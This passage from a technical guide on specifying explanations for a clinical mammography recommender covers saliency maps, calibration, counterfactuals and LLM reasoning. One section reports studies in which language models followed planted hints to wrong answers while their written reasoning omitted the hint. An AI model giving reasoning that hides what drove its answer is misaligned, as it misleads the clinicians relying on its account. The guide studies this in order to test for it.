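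The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, as a sign of anatomical plausibility. At the training hospital, this measure separated correct from incorrect positive findings no better than chance for one network and barely better for the other. The network's confidence did somewhat better, with an AUC of about 0.65. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it only to 50.3%. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice something subtler in a map. But Chapagai and colleagues also show mathematically that, in a common network design, this type of map is an exact rearrangement of the score it is supposed to explain, so it cannot be independent evidence about that score.

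Results in mammography are no better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies. Five judged explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and none tested them with radiologists at work. In the one study that compared standard heat maps with marked lesions, the hottest point was on the lesion in only 30% to 41% of cases.

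The maps may also be worse at locating cancer in dense breasts, where patients need them most. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examined 1,345 images of breasts with cancer and found that Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the cancer in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of others. About half of that gap came from differences between the cancers, mainly because dense breasts more often had calcifications, which the maps located poorly. A removal test suggested that the maps usually marked pixels the networks relied on, and that the networks relied less on the cancer itself when the tissue was dense. Some of the misses may therefore accurately show that a network relied on other parts of the image. The images were digitised films from a single collection, so the percentages may not apply to modern equipment.

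A heat map is therefore a poor safeguard against errors in individual cases. A hospital that buys image-reading software can accept one as a guide to regions worth a second look, but it should ask for hit rates by breast density and should not count the map as the explanation required with each recommendation.

### Plausible highlights that change nothing

A heat map can highlight a lesion that did not affect the network's output, and a list of reasons can include a fact that did not affect the ranking. Suppose the recommender displays "benign finding, category 2" as a reason for ultrasound. If the developer changes that input to "no finding" and the score stays at 0.70, the benign finding was not a reason for the recommendation.

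This removal test is the main check on faithfulness, but its result depends on how the tester removes parts of the input. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven kinds of heat map for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches of each scan, starting with those the map ranked highest, and tracked how fast the network's confidence fell, with a lower average confidence meaning a more faithful map. When they painted the patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, so the map looked barely better than chance. When they made the network skip the patches, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512, and the map looked much better than chance. Black squares are unlike anything in a real scan, so they probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed.

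Replacing an age with zero in a patient's record would also change the output for the wrong reason. The specification should therefore define what replaces a removed input, and the baseline patient's value is the natural choice.

Explanation methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same prediction's inputs was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey also cite a mathematical result that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. A buyer therefore has to test the explanations the product displays, because asking for the "correct" method won't settle the matter.

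### Findings first, recommendation second

A concept bottleneck model makes the explanation part of the calculation. Its first stage predicts named clinical findings, called concepts, from the raw data. Its second stage calculates the recommendation from those findings alone:

c = g(x), then y = h(c)

Here x is the raw data, c is the list of findings and y is the recommendation. In software that reads mammograms, c might include dense tissue, a mass and calcifications, each with a score between 0 and 1. The function g can be a deep network, and h can be a short weighted sum that a doctor can follow.

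In the running case, the radiologist has already named the findings in the image, so the useful concepts would be intermediate judgements, such as the patient's inherited risk and the chance that her tissue is obscuring a cancer. Suppose the screen shows "inherited risk: high", but the patient explains that the relative who had cancer was her stepmother. The doctor can change the concept to "average", and the second stage recalculates the ranking. With a post-hoc list of reasons, the doctor could only note the mistake or correct the record and start again.

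The design has drawbacks. The developer needs training cases in which someone has labelled every concept, and the software can't use a helpful clue that fits none of the concepts. The first stage is still opaque, so the doctor can see that the software rates the risk as high but not necessarily why.

A less obvious problem is leakage. A concept's score is a number such as 0.83, and if the developer trains both stages together, the network can use the decimals to pass on other information. A score labelled "dense tissue" might then also reflect the patient's age or the clinic she attended, and the label would no longer describe it accurately. A buyer can check for leakage by asking the developer to replace the scores with a radiologist's yes-or-no answers. If the recommendations become much less accurate, the scores may have been carrying other information.

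The pneumonia results left open whether a model with built-in explanations can match a standard network on images. *MedicalPatchNet* offers recent evidence from a chest X-ray network that explains its output by assembling it from separate image patches, rather than through a concept bottleneck. Across ten findings, its average AUC was 0.907, against 0.908 for a standard network. Across all 14 findings, its AUC was 0.902 against 0.911, and it detected 76.3% of positive cases, against 79.8% for the standard network. The additional missed cases could matter in cancer screening, so a buyer should compare missed cases as well as AUC.

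### A confidence figure that means what it says

A confidence figure needs a definition that someone can check, because a network's score is not automatically a probability. The recommender's 0.70 for ultrasound, for example, is very unlikely to be the chance that an ultrasound will find cancer, which is far lower for a woman with a benign mammogram. One possible definition is the chance that a panel of breast specialists, given the full record, would rank the same option first.

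A figure is calibrated if it matches what happens. Of all the recommendations displayed with 60% confidence, the panel should agree with about 60%. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a common repair is to divide the score by a constant called the temperature, after converting it to a scale without upper or lower limits:

z = ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With a temperature T of 2, the score of 0.70 becomes 0.60, which is the figure on the example screen. The developer chooses the T that fits best on cases not used in training. Since T is the same for every option, the ranking does not change.

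A temperature that works at the developer's sites may not work elsewhere. In a hypothetical test at a new hospital, the panel reviews 1,000 recommendations:

| Displayed confidence | Recommendations | Panel agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 122 (61%) | 1 point |
| 75% | 300 | 213 (71%) | 4 points |
| 90% | 500 | 405 (81%) | 9 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.9 points. The software's main fault is that it is most overconfident where doctors are most likely to trust it, and the average doesn't show this. The hospital should therefore check each band, and do so separately for women with dense breasts, because overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in another when the groups are combined.

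Chapagai and colleagues' results show the risk of skipping the local test. Their networks still ranked patients well at Stanford, but the cut-off that one network used to report fluid in the lungs no longer suited the new patients. With that cut-off, the network detected 42.4% of such cases at the training hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford.

The hospital should check both whether the confidence figures are calibrated and whether recommendations with higher confidence are right more often. The panel agreed with 740 of the 1,000 recommendations, so software that displayed "74%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor would learn nothing from that figure about her particular patient.

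### Missing facts and unfamiliar patients

A neural network needs a number for every input, so when a fact is missing, the software usually fills in an estimate. If the age at which the patient's mother was diagnosed is blank, the software might insert the average from the training cases, say 62. The network then treats 62 as if someone had recorded it, and the explanation could list "mother's cancer at 62" as a reason. The display should label every estimated value as an estimate rather than present it as a fact about the patient.

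An unusual value can be a typing error or a real peculiarity of the patient. A simple rule can flag a value outside the range of the training data, such as an age of 147. Such a rule does not catch unusual combinations, such as an age of 30 and menopause at 50 in the same record. To detect these, the developer can measure how far the whole record lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data.

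The warning about the validated population should start from a written list of patients for whom the developer has no adequate results. For the recommender, the list might include women under 45, women with breast implants and women who have already had breast cancer. Doctors can read the list, and the software can check patients against it with ordinary IF–THEN rules.

The confidence figure cannot replace this warning. A network can report high confidence for a patient unlike any in its training data, and Chapagai and colleagues note that many errors at a new hospital are silent, because the wrong output appears with as much confidence as a correct one. When the population warning appears, the software should withhold the confidence figure, since nobody has checked it for such patients.

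### Acceptance tests for the recommender

Before accepting the software, the hospital can run three tests on records from its own past patients, including enough women with dense breasts. The thresholds below are invented starting points.

The first test is to remove a cited reason and check that the output changes. Winikoff and colleagues suggest the same approach, running a system on hypothetical cases to confirm that varying the stated reasons changes what it does. For each of 200 patients, the tester replaces the leading reason with the baseline value and records the new score. In the running case, replacing dense tissue lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.35, so the reason passes. The drop of 0.35 differs from the Shapley value of 0.27, as expected, because the Shapley value divides the joint effect of tissue and family history between them. The test should therefore check the direction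 and order of the changes, not their exact size.

The tester also replaces each reason that the screen left out. If one of these moves the score more than the displayed reasons do, the explanation has omitted something important. A reasonable threshold is that, in 95% of patients, the leading reason moves the score in the right direction and by more than any omitted reason. The tester has to change all inputs that carry the same information at the same time. Otherwise, after the tester changed the category, the network could still pick up "dense tissue" from the text, and a valid reason would fail the test.

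In the second test, the tester runs the explanation five times for each patient with different random numbers. The same reasons should appear in the same order in at least 95% of patients. The tester then makes a change too small to matter, such as adding a month to the patient's age, and checks that the reasons stay the same. The developer should also compare the displayed reasons with an exact calculation on grouped inputs, because a method can give consistent but wrong reasons.

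The third test checks calibration, with a limit of five percentage points in each band. It needs the most cases. To measure agreement of about 60% to within five points, the panel has to review roughly 370 recommendations in that band:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369

Few hospitals could ask specialists to do this for every band before buying. A hospital can provisionally accept the developer's results from other sites, review a smaller sample of its own to catch gross errors, and complete the test during the first year of use. All three tests need repeating whenever the developer retrains the network, because the reasons and the confidence can change even if overall accuracy does not.

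The third line of the specification is therefore:

With every recommendation, the recommender shall display up to three main reasons in clinical terms, the baseline patient used for comparison, a calibrated confidence and what it means, and any missing, estimated or unusual inputs. If the patient is outside the validated population, it shall display a warning instead of the confidence. It shall treat inputs that carry the same information as one reason. Before acceptance and after every retraining, the developer shall demonstrate that repeated explanations agree, and that replacing a displayed reason with its baseline value moves the output in the stated direction and by more than replacing any omitted reason does. The developer shall also demonstrate that confidence matches observed agreement to within five percentage points, both overall and for women with dense breasts. The hospital may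 complete this last test on its own patients within a year.

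## Specifying explanation that clinicians can ask for at any time

The brief display gives two reasons for ranking ultrasound first, but the doctor had expected annual mammograms. She might ask why ultrasound ranks above them, whether the ranking would change if a fact in the record were different, or why the software gave different advice last year. Each question needs its own calculation, so a contract that requires only "explanations on request" could leave her with an answer to just one of them.

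### Why ultrasound and not annual mammograms

A contrastive answer explains the difference between two options' scores. To produce one, the developer can calculate each option's Shapley values, which divide its score among the inputs, and subtract one set from the other.

In the earlier invented figures, ultrasound scored 0.70 for the patient and 0.20 for the baseline woman, who is 60 and has non-dense tissue and no family history. Suppose annual mammograms score 0.52 for the patient and 0.80 for the baseline woman. Subtracting the mammogram score from the ultrasound score gives 0.18 for the patient and −0.60 for the baseline woman, a difference of 0.78.

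| Input | Share of the ultrasound score | Share of the annual mammogram score | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tissue | 0.27 | −0.24 | 0.51 |
| Mother's cancer at 44 | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.32 |
| Age 47 | 0.06 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.50 | −0.28 | 0.78 |

The screen could show this in two sentences: "Ultrasound ranks above annual mammograms because the patient has dense tissue and her mother had cancer at 44. The patient's age slightly favours annual mammograms." The second sentence is useful because it gives the doctor the one fact in the record that supports her expectation.

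### What would reverse the ranking

The software can answer the simplest "what if?" questions without an explanation method. The doctor changes a fact in a copy of the record, and the software runs the network again. For example, if the mother's cancer had appeared at 54, the gap would fall to 0.05 and ultrasound would stay first. This answer is faithful as long as the software uses the same version of the network that made the recommendation.

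The doctor can also ask what would have to be different for annual mammograms to come first. The answer is a counterfactual explanation, which *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* describes as the smallest changes to a case that would change a model's decision. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ in P, subject to g(x′) < 0

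Here x is the patient's record, x′ is an altered copy, P is the set of records that could describe a real patient, and g is the gap between ultrasound and annual mammograms. The distance d measures how much the copy differs from the original:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rᵢ

Each rᵢ is the typical spread of input i among patients, which puts years and other units on a common scale. Suppose r is 12 years for the mother's age at diagnosis and 10 years for the patient's own age. Suppose also that changing dense tissue to non-dense counts as a distance of 2, and deleting the mother's cancer as 3. The search then compares altered records like these (invented figures):

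| Change to the record | Distance | Gap | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's diagnosis at 54 | 0.83 | 0.05 | Ultrasound |
| Mother's diagnosis at 57 | 1.08 | 0.01 | Ultrasound |
| Mother's diagnosis at 58 | 1.17 | −0.01 | Annual mammograms |
| Patient aged 60 | 1.30 | 0.21 | Ultrasound |
| Non-dense tissue | 2.00 | −0.41 | Annual mammograms |
| No cancer in the mother | 3.00 | −0.22 | Annual mammograms |

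The smallest change that reverses the ranking is a diagnosis at age 58. The software can find such a change by trying every combination of values when there are only a few clinical inputs. If there are hundreds, it usually starts from the patient's record and adjusts the inputs step by step in the direction that closes the gap fastest, with a penalty for moving further from the record. The mathematics is the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the inputs change.

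The answer depends on how the developer measures distance. If r for the mother's age at diagnosis were 5 years, a diagnosis at 58 would be 2.8 units away, and non-dense tissue would become the nearest change. Both answers describe the network correctly. The developer should therefore document the distance measure, and the software should offer more than one counterfactual, as toolkits such as DiCE do.

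Winikoff and colleagues also list the reverse question of which changes would leave the output unchanged. In this case, ultrasound stays first if the mother was diagnosed at any age up to 57. That range is more useful than a single tipping point to a patient who remembers only that her mother was "around 50".

### Patients who could not exist

Without the restriction to P, the search can return an impossible patient. It might move the mother's diagnosis to age 75 when she is only 70, or change the coded breast density but leave "dense tissue" in the radiologist's text. Tiny changes to dozens of inputs at once can also often reverse a neural network's output. A list of 40 such changes would correctly solve the optimisation problem but be of no use to a doctor.

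The developer can limit each answer to three changes, make linked inputs change together, and reject any altered record that is further from the training cases than real patients' records usually are. Using a past patient's record as the altered record would guarantee that such a patient could exist, but it would also show the doctor another patient's data.

A possible patient can differ from the real one in ways the real patient cannot change. For example, the heart disease paper includes a higher age among the changes that would move a low-risk patient into the high-risk class. Nobody can act on that, but it helps a doctor check how close the patient is to the boundary. Software for clinicians should keep such answers but avoid presenting them as advice.

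### A changed record is not a treated patient

Readers can easily mistake a counterfactual for a prediction of what treatment would do. In the heart disease paper's example, a patient's high-risk label would change if her ST-segment depression fell from 1.8 to 0.4 and her LDL cholesterol fell by about 30 mg/dL. The paper suggests that doctors and patients could discuss these changes as goals, if they are medically possible. Lowering LDL cholesterol is a sensible goal because clinical trials support it. But ST-segment depression is a change on a heart tracing that can indicate poor blood supply, and a treatment that only made the tracing look normal would not improve the heart's condition.

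*LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations applied to functional connectivity analysis* makes the mistake more clearly when it reports that slightly adjusting the connectivity values between brain regions can bring the condition of a patient with schizophrenia close to that of a healthy person. The researchers changed only the values given to a model, not the connectivity in any patient's brain. *Counterfactual Modeling With Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design* similarly presents counterfactuals about sleep, blood glucose and activity as plausible interventions for a patient with high predicted stress, but their plausibility is not evidence that they would reduce her stress.

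The pneumonia models of the 1990s show how misleading this reading can be. For one of them, a correct counterfactual would have been that a patient's predicted risk of death would fall if she had asthma. Nobody would act on that, but the same error is harder to spot when the input is something a patient can change. Suppose the recommender's answer is that annual mammograms would rank first if the patient were not taking hormone therapy. She might stop taking it. But the network has learned only how women on hormone therapy differ from other women, including in age, symptoms and how closely their doctors follow them, so its answer does not predict the effect of stopping.

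The display should therefore describe how the software behaves ("the ranking would differ for a record without hormone therapy") and refer clinicians to a guideline or a colleague for questions about treatment.

### Conversation as a layer over the recommender

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text piece by piece, based on the text so far. It could let the doctor type her questions in ordinary language. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give LLMs in decision-making, includes systems in which the LLM explains another model's output. One of these, a dialogue system by Slack and colleagues, offers counterfactuals.

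In this design, the recommender still produces the ranking. If the doctor types "would it matter if her mum had been older?", the LLM turns the question into an instruction to change one input, the recommender runs again, and the LLM puts the result into words. The LLM might change the wrong input, such as the patient's age instead of the mother's, or add a reason that the calculation did not produce, such as "ultrasound is better for younger women".

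Both failures are detectable, because the software can display the change it made next to the answer, and a tester can compare every reason in the text with the calculated result. The layer therefore adds a risk of mistranslation, but the hospital can check for it.

The same review describes LLMs that generate arguments against a decision, such as arguments for another diagnosis. A doctor could use one to get the strongest argument for annual mammograms. But that argument would be a justification in ISO/IEC's sense, and would not explain why the recommender ranked annual mammograms second.

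### The language model as the recommender

An LLM can also read the record and make the recommendation itself. Before answering, it often writes out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought. The answer comes from a calculation over billions of weights, and the steps may not describe what mattered in that calculation, even though they look like the explanation a doctor would want.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the chain must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. A chain containing excellent medical reasoning could still fail the first three conditions.

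Medical studies suggest this is common. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that it said supported each one. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

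In another experiment, the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

Removing cited evidence changed the answer more often in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), which tested six models on 150 questions from the same source. Deleting a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer for 23.3% of concepts (21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong). Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only about 9% on average. A second LLM giving the same answer therefore does little to confirm the first one's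 reasons.

Bolla and colleagues suggest that the models reach correct answers through shortcuts and add the reasons afterwards. Part of the result may instead arise because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on those steps' influence.

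Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinically important details in questions, such as a patient's sex or the severity of a condition, and examined both the reasoning text and the answer. Among 11 openly available models, most of them small, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. For example, after "acute" mountain sickness was changed to "chronic", one model's reasoning was still about the acute form. Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake, but it is harder to excuse reasoning about a condition that the question no longer mentioned.

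The experiments with hints are the strongest evidence, because the hint demonstrably changed the answer and the explanation left it out. The same pattern appears outside medicine. Barez and colleagues report work by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But a study of a model's internal calculations also found an unfaithful explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly used something like a lookup table of approximate sums, but its explanation described only the digit-carrying method taught in school.

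In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study, physicians described checking an LLM's answers by challenging it with further questions. A doctor who types "shouldn't annual mammograms come first?" may be giving the LLM a hint, and if it then agrees, she has learned very little. She does better to ask for its reasons before giving her view.

This evidence is limited because the experiments used exam questions rather than patients' records, and newer models have replaced those that Afolabi and colleagues tested. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) finds no test in medicine that measures the faithfulness of free-text reasoning over the course of a patient's care. Yet 14 of the 35 medical AI papers that Barez and colleagues classified treated the chain of thought as a working account of how the model reached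 its answer.

Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but verifying it before treating it as an explanation. In a hospital, an LLM's reasoning can therefore help a doctor think about a case, but it cannot meet the requirement for faithful reasons without tests on that product. If the LLM also reads images, *A Rationale-Conditioned Image-Contrast Audit of OCT Dependence in Vision-Language Models* offers one such test, which keeps the written rationale fixed and replaces the eye scan with a plain grey image. If the score barely changes, the image added little to what the rationale already contained. A tester could do the same with a mammogram.

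### Whether the cited sources support the claims

A conversational system may also cite guidelines and studies. The physicians in the interview study reported that checking references made them feel secure, but the references often do not justify that feeling. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support from the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

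More recent models do better when they work from a fixed set of documents, though results vary widely. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions and relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They instructed the models to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. GPT-5.4 supplied exact quotations that fully supported 75.6% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%.

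Most of the claims without full support had partial support. For example, a claim that ultrasound finds more cancers in dense breasts but causes more false alarms might come with a quotation about the cancers alone. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the model had often quoted too little of the available evidence. The researchers used an LLM to judge the level of support. They had first validated its judgements against people's, but the exact percentages are still less certain than the differences between models.

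A developer can therefore improve citations by checking each claim separately and searching again when the quotation doesn't support it. But even a perfect citation shows only that a claim is true. A guideline that supports ultrasound for dense breasts would be an accurate source for the recommendation even if the network had ranked ultrasound first for some other reason.

### Why the advice has changed since last year

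Suppose the recommender ranked annual mammograms first for a patient last year and now ranks ultrasound first. The change could come from her health, a correction to her record, or a software update, but she will probably assume that her risk has risen.

The developer can separate these causes by running both versions of the software on both versions of the record. Suppose the only relevant change in the record is that the mother's age at diagnosis, which last year's record gave as 50, is now 44. The gaps in favour of ultrasound might be (invented figures):

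| | Last year's record | This year's record |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's software | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Current software | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The gap has grown by 0.28, of which the corrected record accounts for 0.08 (moving across either row) and the software update for 0.20 (moving down either column). The update reversed the ranking, since last year's software would still rank annual mammograms first today, and the current software would have ranked ultrasound first last year. Nothing about the woman herself has changed. When the effect of the correction differs between the two rows, the developer can average the two values, which amounts to a Shapley calculation with two inputs.

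The doctor needs a short history that gives the date of each recommendation, the option ranked first, and the cause of any change. Winfield and colleagues cite a definition of transparency that includes explanations of a system's status over a period as well as at one moment. The history should come from stored results, and an LLM should at most put them into words, because no test exists for written reasoning over time. The history appears only when the doctor opens it, so it falls short of the continuous explanation of level 5, which the hospital has decided not to require.

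### What the hospital has to store

A comparison like this is impossible unless somebody kept last year's record and last year's software. Winfield and colleagues consider an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder essential for autonomous systems, but their draft standard specifies its functions only in very general terms. A hospital has to write its own list. For each recommendation, the log should contain:

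- the inputs exactly as the network received them, including estimated values
- the version of the network and its settings, including the baseline patient and any random numbers
- the scores, and the explanation that appeared on the screen
- the doctor's questions, the answers, and any passages the software quoted
- the time and the user

The IEEE standard's working group debated whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an interpreted account, which could introduce its own errors. Storing both the raw values and the displayed text avoids the choice, because an investigator can check one against the other.

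Replay means rerunning an old case on the old version of the model and getting the same result. This is easy for the hypothetical recommender, because its 1,500,000 weights take up about 6 megabytes at four bytes each, so the developer can keep every version it has released. An LLM is harder to replay. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* notes that the same prompt may not produce the same output and that versions change rapidly. An outside company may also withdraw the version the hospital used. The stored text is then the only reliable evidence of what the doctor read, so regenerating an explanation cannot replace storing the original.

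The log should last as long as the patient's record and have the same protection. An explanation requested during a complaint two years later depends on it as much as one requested during the appointment.

### Response times and people to ask

Answering a "what if?" question takes one run of the network. Searching over ten grouped inputs takes perhaps a few thousand runs, which finish in a few seconds at most, so a five-second limit for standard questions is realistic. LLMs also respond within seconds, though their speed is little guide to how long a doctor needs to check the response.

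The software cannot answer some of the doctor's questions, such as whether stopping hormone therapy would help or why the developer left out women with implants. A conversational layer is likely to produce a fluent answer anyway, so the developer has to define which questions it must not answer and whom the doctor should ask instead. For the mammogram recommender, this could be a named breast specialist at the hospital for clinical questions and a contact at the developer for technical ones. A reply within one working day would be enough because the follow-up decision is not urgent, but software for emergencies would need someone on call.

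### The cost in attention

An explanation takes seconds to produce but can take much longer to check. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that verifying one reference given only by author and year takes about 2 to 5 minutes. At that rate, an answer with five such references would take a doctor 10 to 25 minutes to check. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10 minutes to an hour per review evaluating and fact-checking LLM answers. Few doctors could spend that long while treating patients.

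Presenting the explanation in layers spares most appointments most of this burden. One tap from the brief explanation opens the contrastive answer, the smallest change that would reverse the ranking, and the history. Conversation, quoted passages and the full log are one level further down, for patients whose cases are disputed or who have their own questions. Winikoff and colleagues describe the same approach, a partial high-level answer that the user can expand where necessary.

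Each layer has to be complete enough for a doctor to stop reading there. If the first layer leaves out the warning that BRCA1 status is missing, a doctor in a hurry will never see it. Quoting a source is also more useful than only citing it, because a doctor can read a 30-word quotation next to the claim in about ten seconds, whereas a bare citation sends her to another document. The hospital can use the log to see which questions doctors ask most. If they ask the same one about nearly every patient, the answer belongs in the brief explanation.

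### Testing the answers

The hospital can test these functions on copies of its own past records. The pass marks below are invented starting points.

| Function | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive answer | Replace the leading reason with its baseline value and measure the gap between the two options | The gap moves in the stated direction in 95 of 100 cases |
| "What if?" | Edit the record by hand, run the recommender, and compare the ranking with the answer | 100 of 100 |
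| Counterfactual | Apply the stated change and check that the ranking reverses; two doctors judge whether such a patient could exist | Reverses in 100 of 100; possible in 95 |
| Conversation | Ask each question neutrally, then with a wrong suggestion added, and compare the stated reasons with the calculated ones | Same, correct reasons in 95 of 100 |
| Citations | Two reviewers grade each source as fully, partly or not supporting its claim | Full support for 95 of 100 claims |
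| Limits | Ask about the effects of treatment | Declines and gives the contact in 100 of 100 |
| History and replay | After an update, rerun old cases on the old version | Same scores and stored text in 100 of 100 |

Two reviewers grade the citations independently and settle disagreements by consensus, as in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, none of the 14 models would pass that test from prompting alone, so a developer would have to add its own check of each claim or leave citations out.

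A function that passes all 100 test cases may still fail sometimes. With no failures in n cases, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 3% here. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 cases without a failure. Testing that many is practical for "what if?" answers and replay because a program can check them without a doctor.

The fourth line of the specification is therefore:

> For every recommendation, the software shall explain on request why it ranked one option above another, how changing a fact would affect the ranking, the smallest plausible change that would reverse it, and why it differs from earlier rankings. It shall respond within five seconds and shall not present the result of changing an input as the effect of a treatment. The developer may use a language model to word the answers but not to supply the reasons, and any source the model cites shall appear with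 a quotation that fully supports the claim. When the software cannot answer, it shall display the name of a person who will reply within one working day. The developer and hospital shall store the inputs, software version, scores, displayed explanation, questions and answers for as long as the patient's record, and shall be able to replay any case after an update. The developer shall ensure that these functions pass the hospital's tests before acceptance and after every update.

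## Deciding how much of the training data clinicians may see

The doctor who expected annual mammograms needs to know whether the training data included women like this patient, and how well the software performed for them. She might also want to see the 100,000 cases behind the software's reasons, but at a minute per case that would take her about 1,670 hours, and she would still not know what the network had learned from them.

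A page of text and a few counts can answer much of both questions. Some forms of access reveal more about the women in the data yet inform the doctor less. A hospital should therefore ask for a more revealing form only if it answers a question that the others do not.

### A written summary

The least revealing form is a description of where the data came from. For the mammogram recommender, it might read (with invented details):

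> We trained the software on 100,000 annual mammogram reports written at 10 US clinics between 2014 and 2021. We recorded cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within two years, and no cancer if the woman had two years of normal imaging. We left out women with breast implants or earlier breast cancer. One clinic supplied 38% of the cases. Ethnicity is missing for 21%.

Even one sentence about the training data could change what a doctor does. If she reads that women with implants were excluded, and her patient has implants, she knows that the software learned nothing from similar patients. Such exclusions are common. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* used images from 23,057 women at four Emory University hospital sites, excluding women flagged for implants or a history of breast cancer.

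The sentence on how the developer defined cancer deserves the most attention, because the network learns to reproduce that definition. *Mammography-based artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection, diagnosis, and BI-RADS categorization* required surgery or a biopsy to confirm an abnormality, and more than two years of normal follow-up imaging to confirm that a woman had none. A less careful developer might count every woman with no recorded cancer as healthy, including those who moved away and were diagnosed elsewhere.

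A poor definition can harm a whole group of patients. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for allocating care that used past healthcare costs as a measure of need. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill they were. A doctor could have spotted the danger from one line of documentation that defined need as past healthcare costs.

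*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* sorts the factors that affect mammography data into clinical, demographic, technical and screening-process groups, and warns that a product may work less well where these factors differ from its training data. The recommender takes reports rather than images as input, so the make of the X-ray machine probably affects it less than how radiologists word their findings and how often women attend screening.

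### Standards for documenting a dataset

A hospital can draw its list of questions from the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international programme on bias in health data. Alderman and colleagues present the 29 recommendations, of which 18 cover what people who build datasets should document, and 11 cover what people who use them, such as AI developers, should check and report.

Several of the 18 cover information that a developer would probably not volunteer. The documentation should state which groups are missing and why, how many entries say "unknown" or "other", who assigned the labels, and how medical practice or record-keeping changed over the period. Alderman and colleagues accept that commercial interests can conflict with this openness. They argue that a summary is still valuable even if the developer never shares the data, and that a developer who cannot supply some of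 the documentation should explain why.

The recommendations are expert opinion and do not come from tests of whether documentation makes AI safer. More than 350 people from 58 countries took part in the programme, but the online voting rounds were a weak filter. Excluding an item required 75% of voters to agree, and none was excluded. A two-day meeting of 26 people then removed three items and added one. Participation in the online rounds fell from 194 people to 71, although the last round concerned only a single late item.

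Regulators have done more to recognise the recommendations than to enforce them. Laws and Cockburn (2025) report in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that the British and Australian device regulators have acknowledged them, but that developers still lack practical tools for applying them and that applying them in full may be expensive. Laws helped write the recommendations, so these admissions are more informative than the commentary's general enthusiasm.

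ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) provides a second list in its part on datasets, with headings that include provenance, properties, purposes, biases and limitations, preparation and maintenance. ISO/IEC accepts that some disclosures are inappropriate, for example if a contract forbids them or they would do more harm than good. A hospital that cites the taxonomy in a contract should therefore require a written reason for each omission.

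Documentation also goes out of date. *In the Picture* (2025) points out that researchers often discover biases, shortcuts and other problems in a medical imaging dataset only after it is public, and proposes a living review that links these findings to the datasets. Outsiders can't find such problems in a private dataset, so the developer has to look for them and update the summary.

### What developers disclose at present

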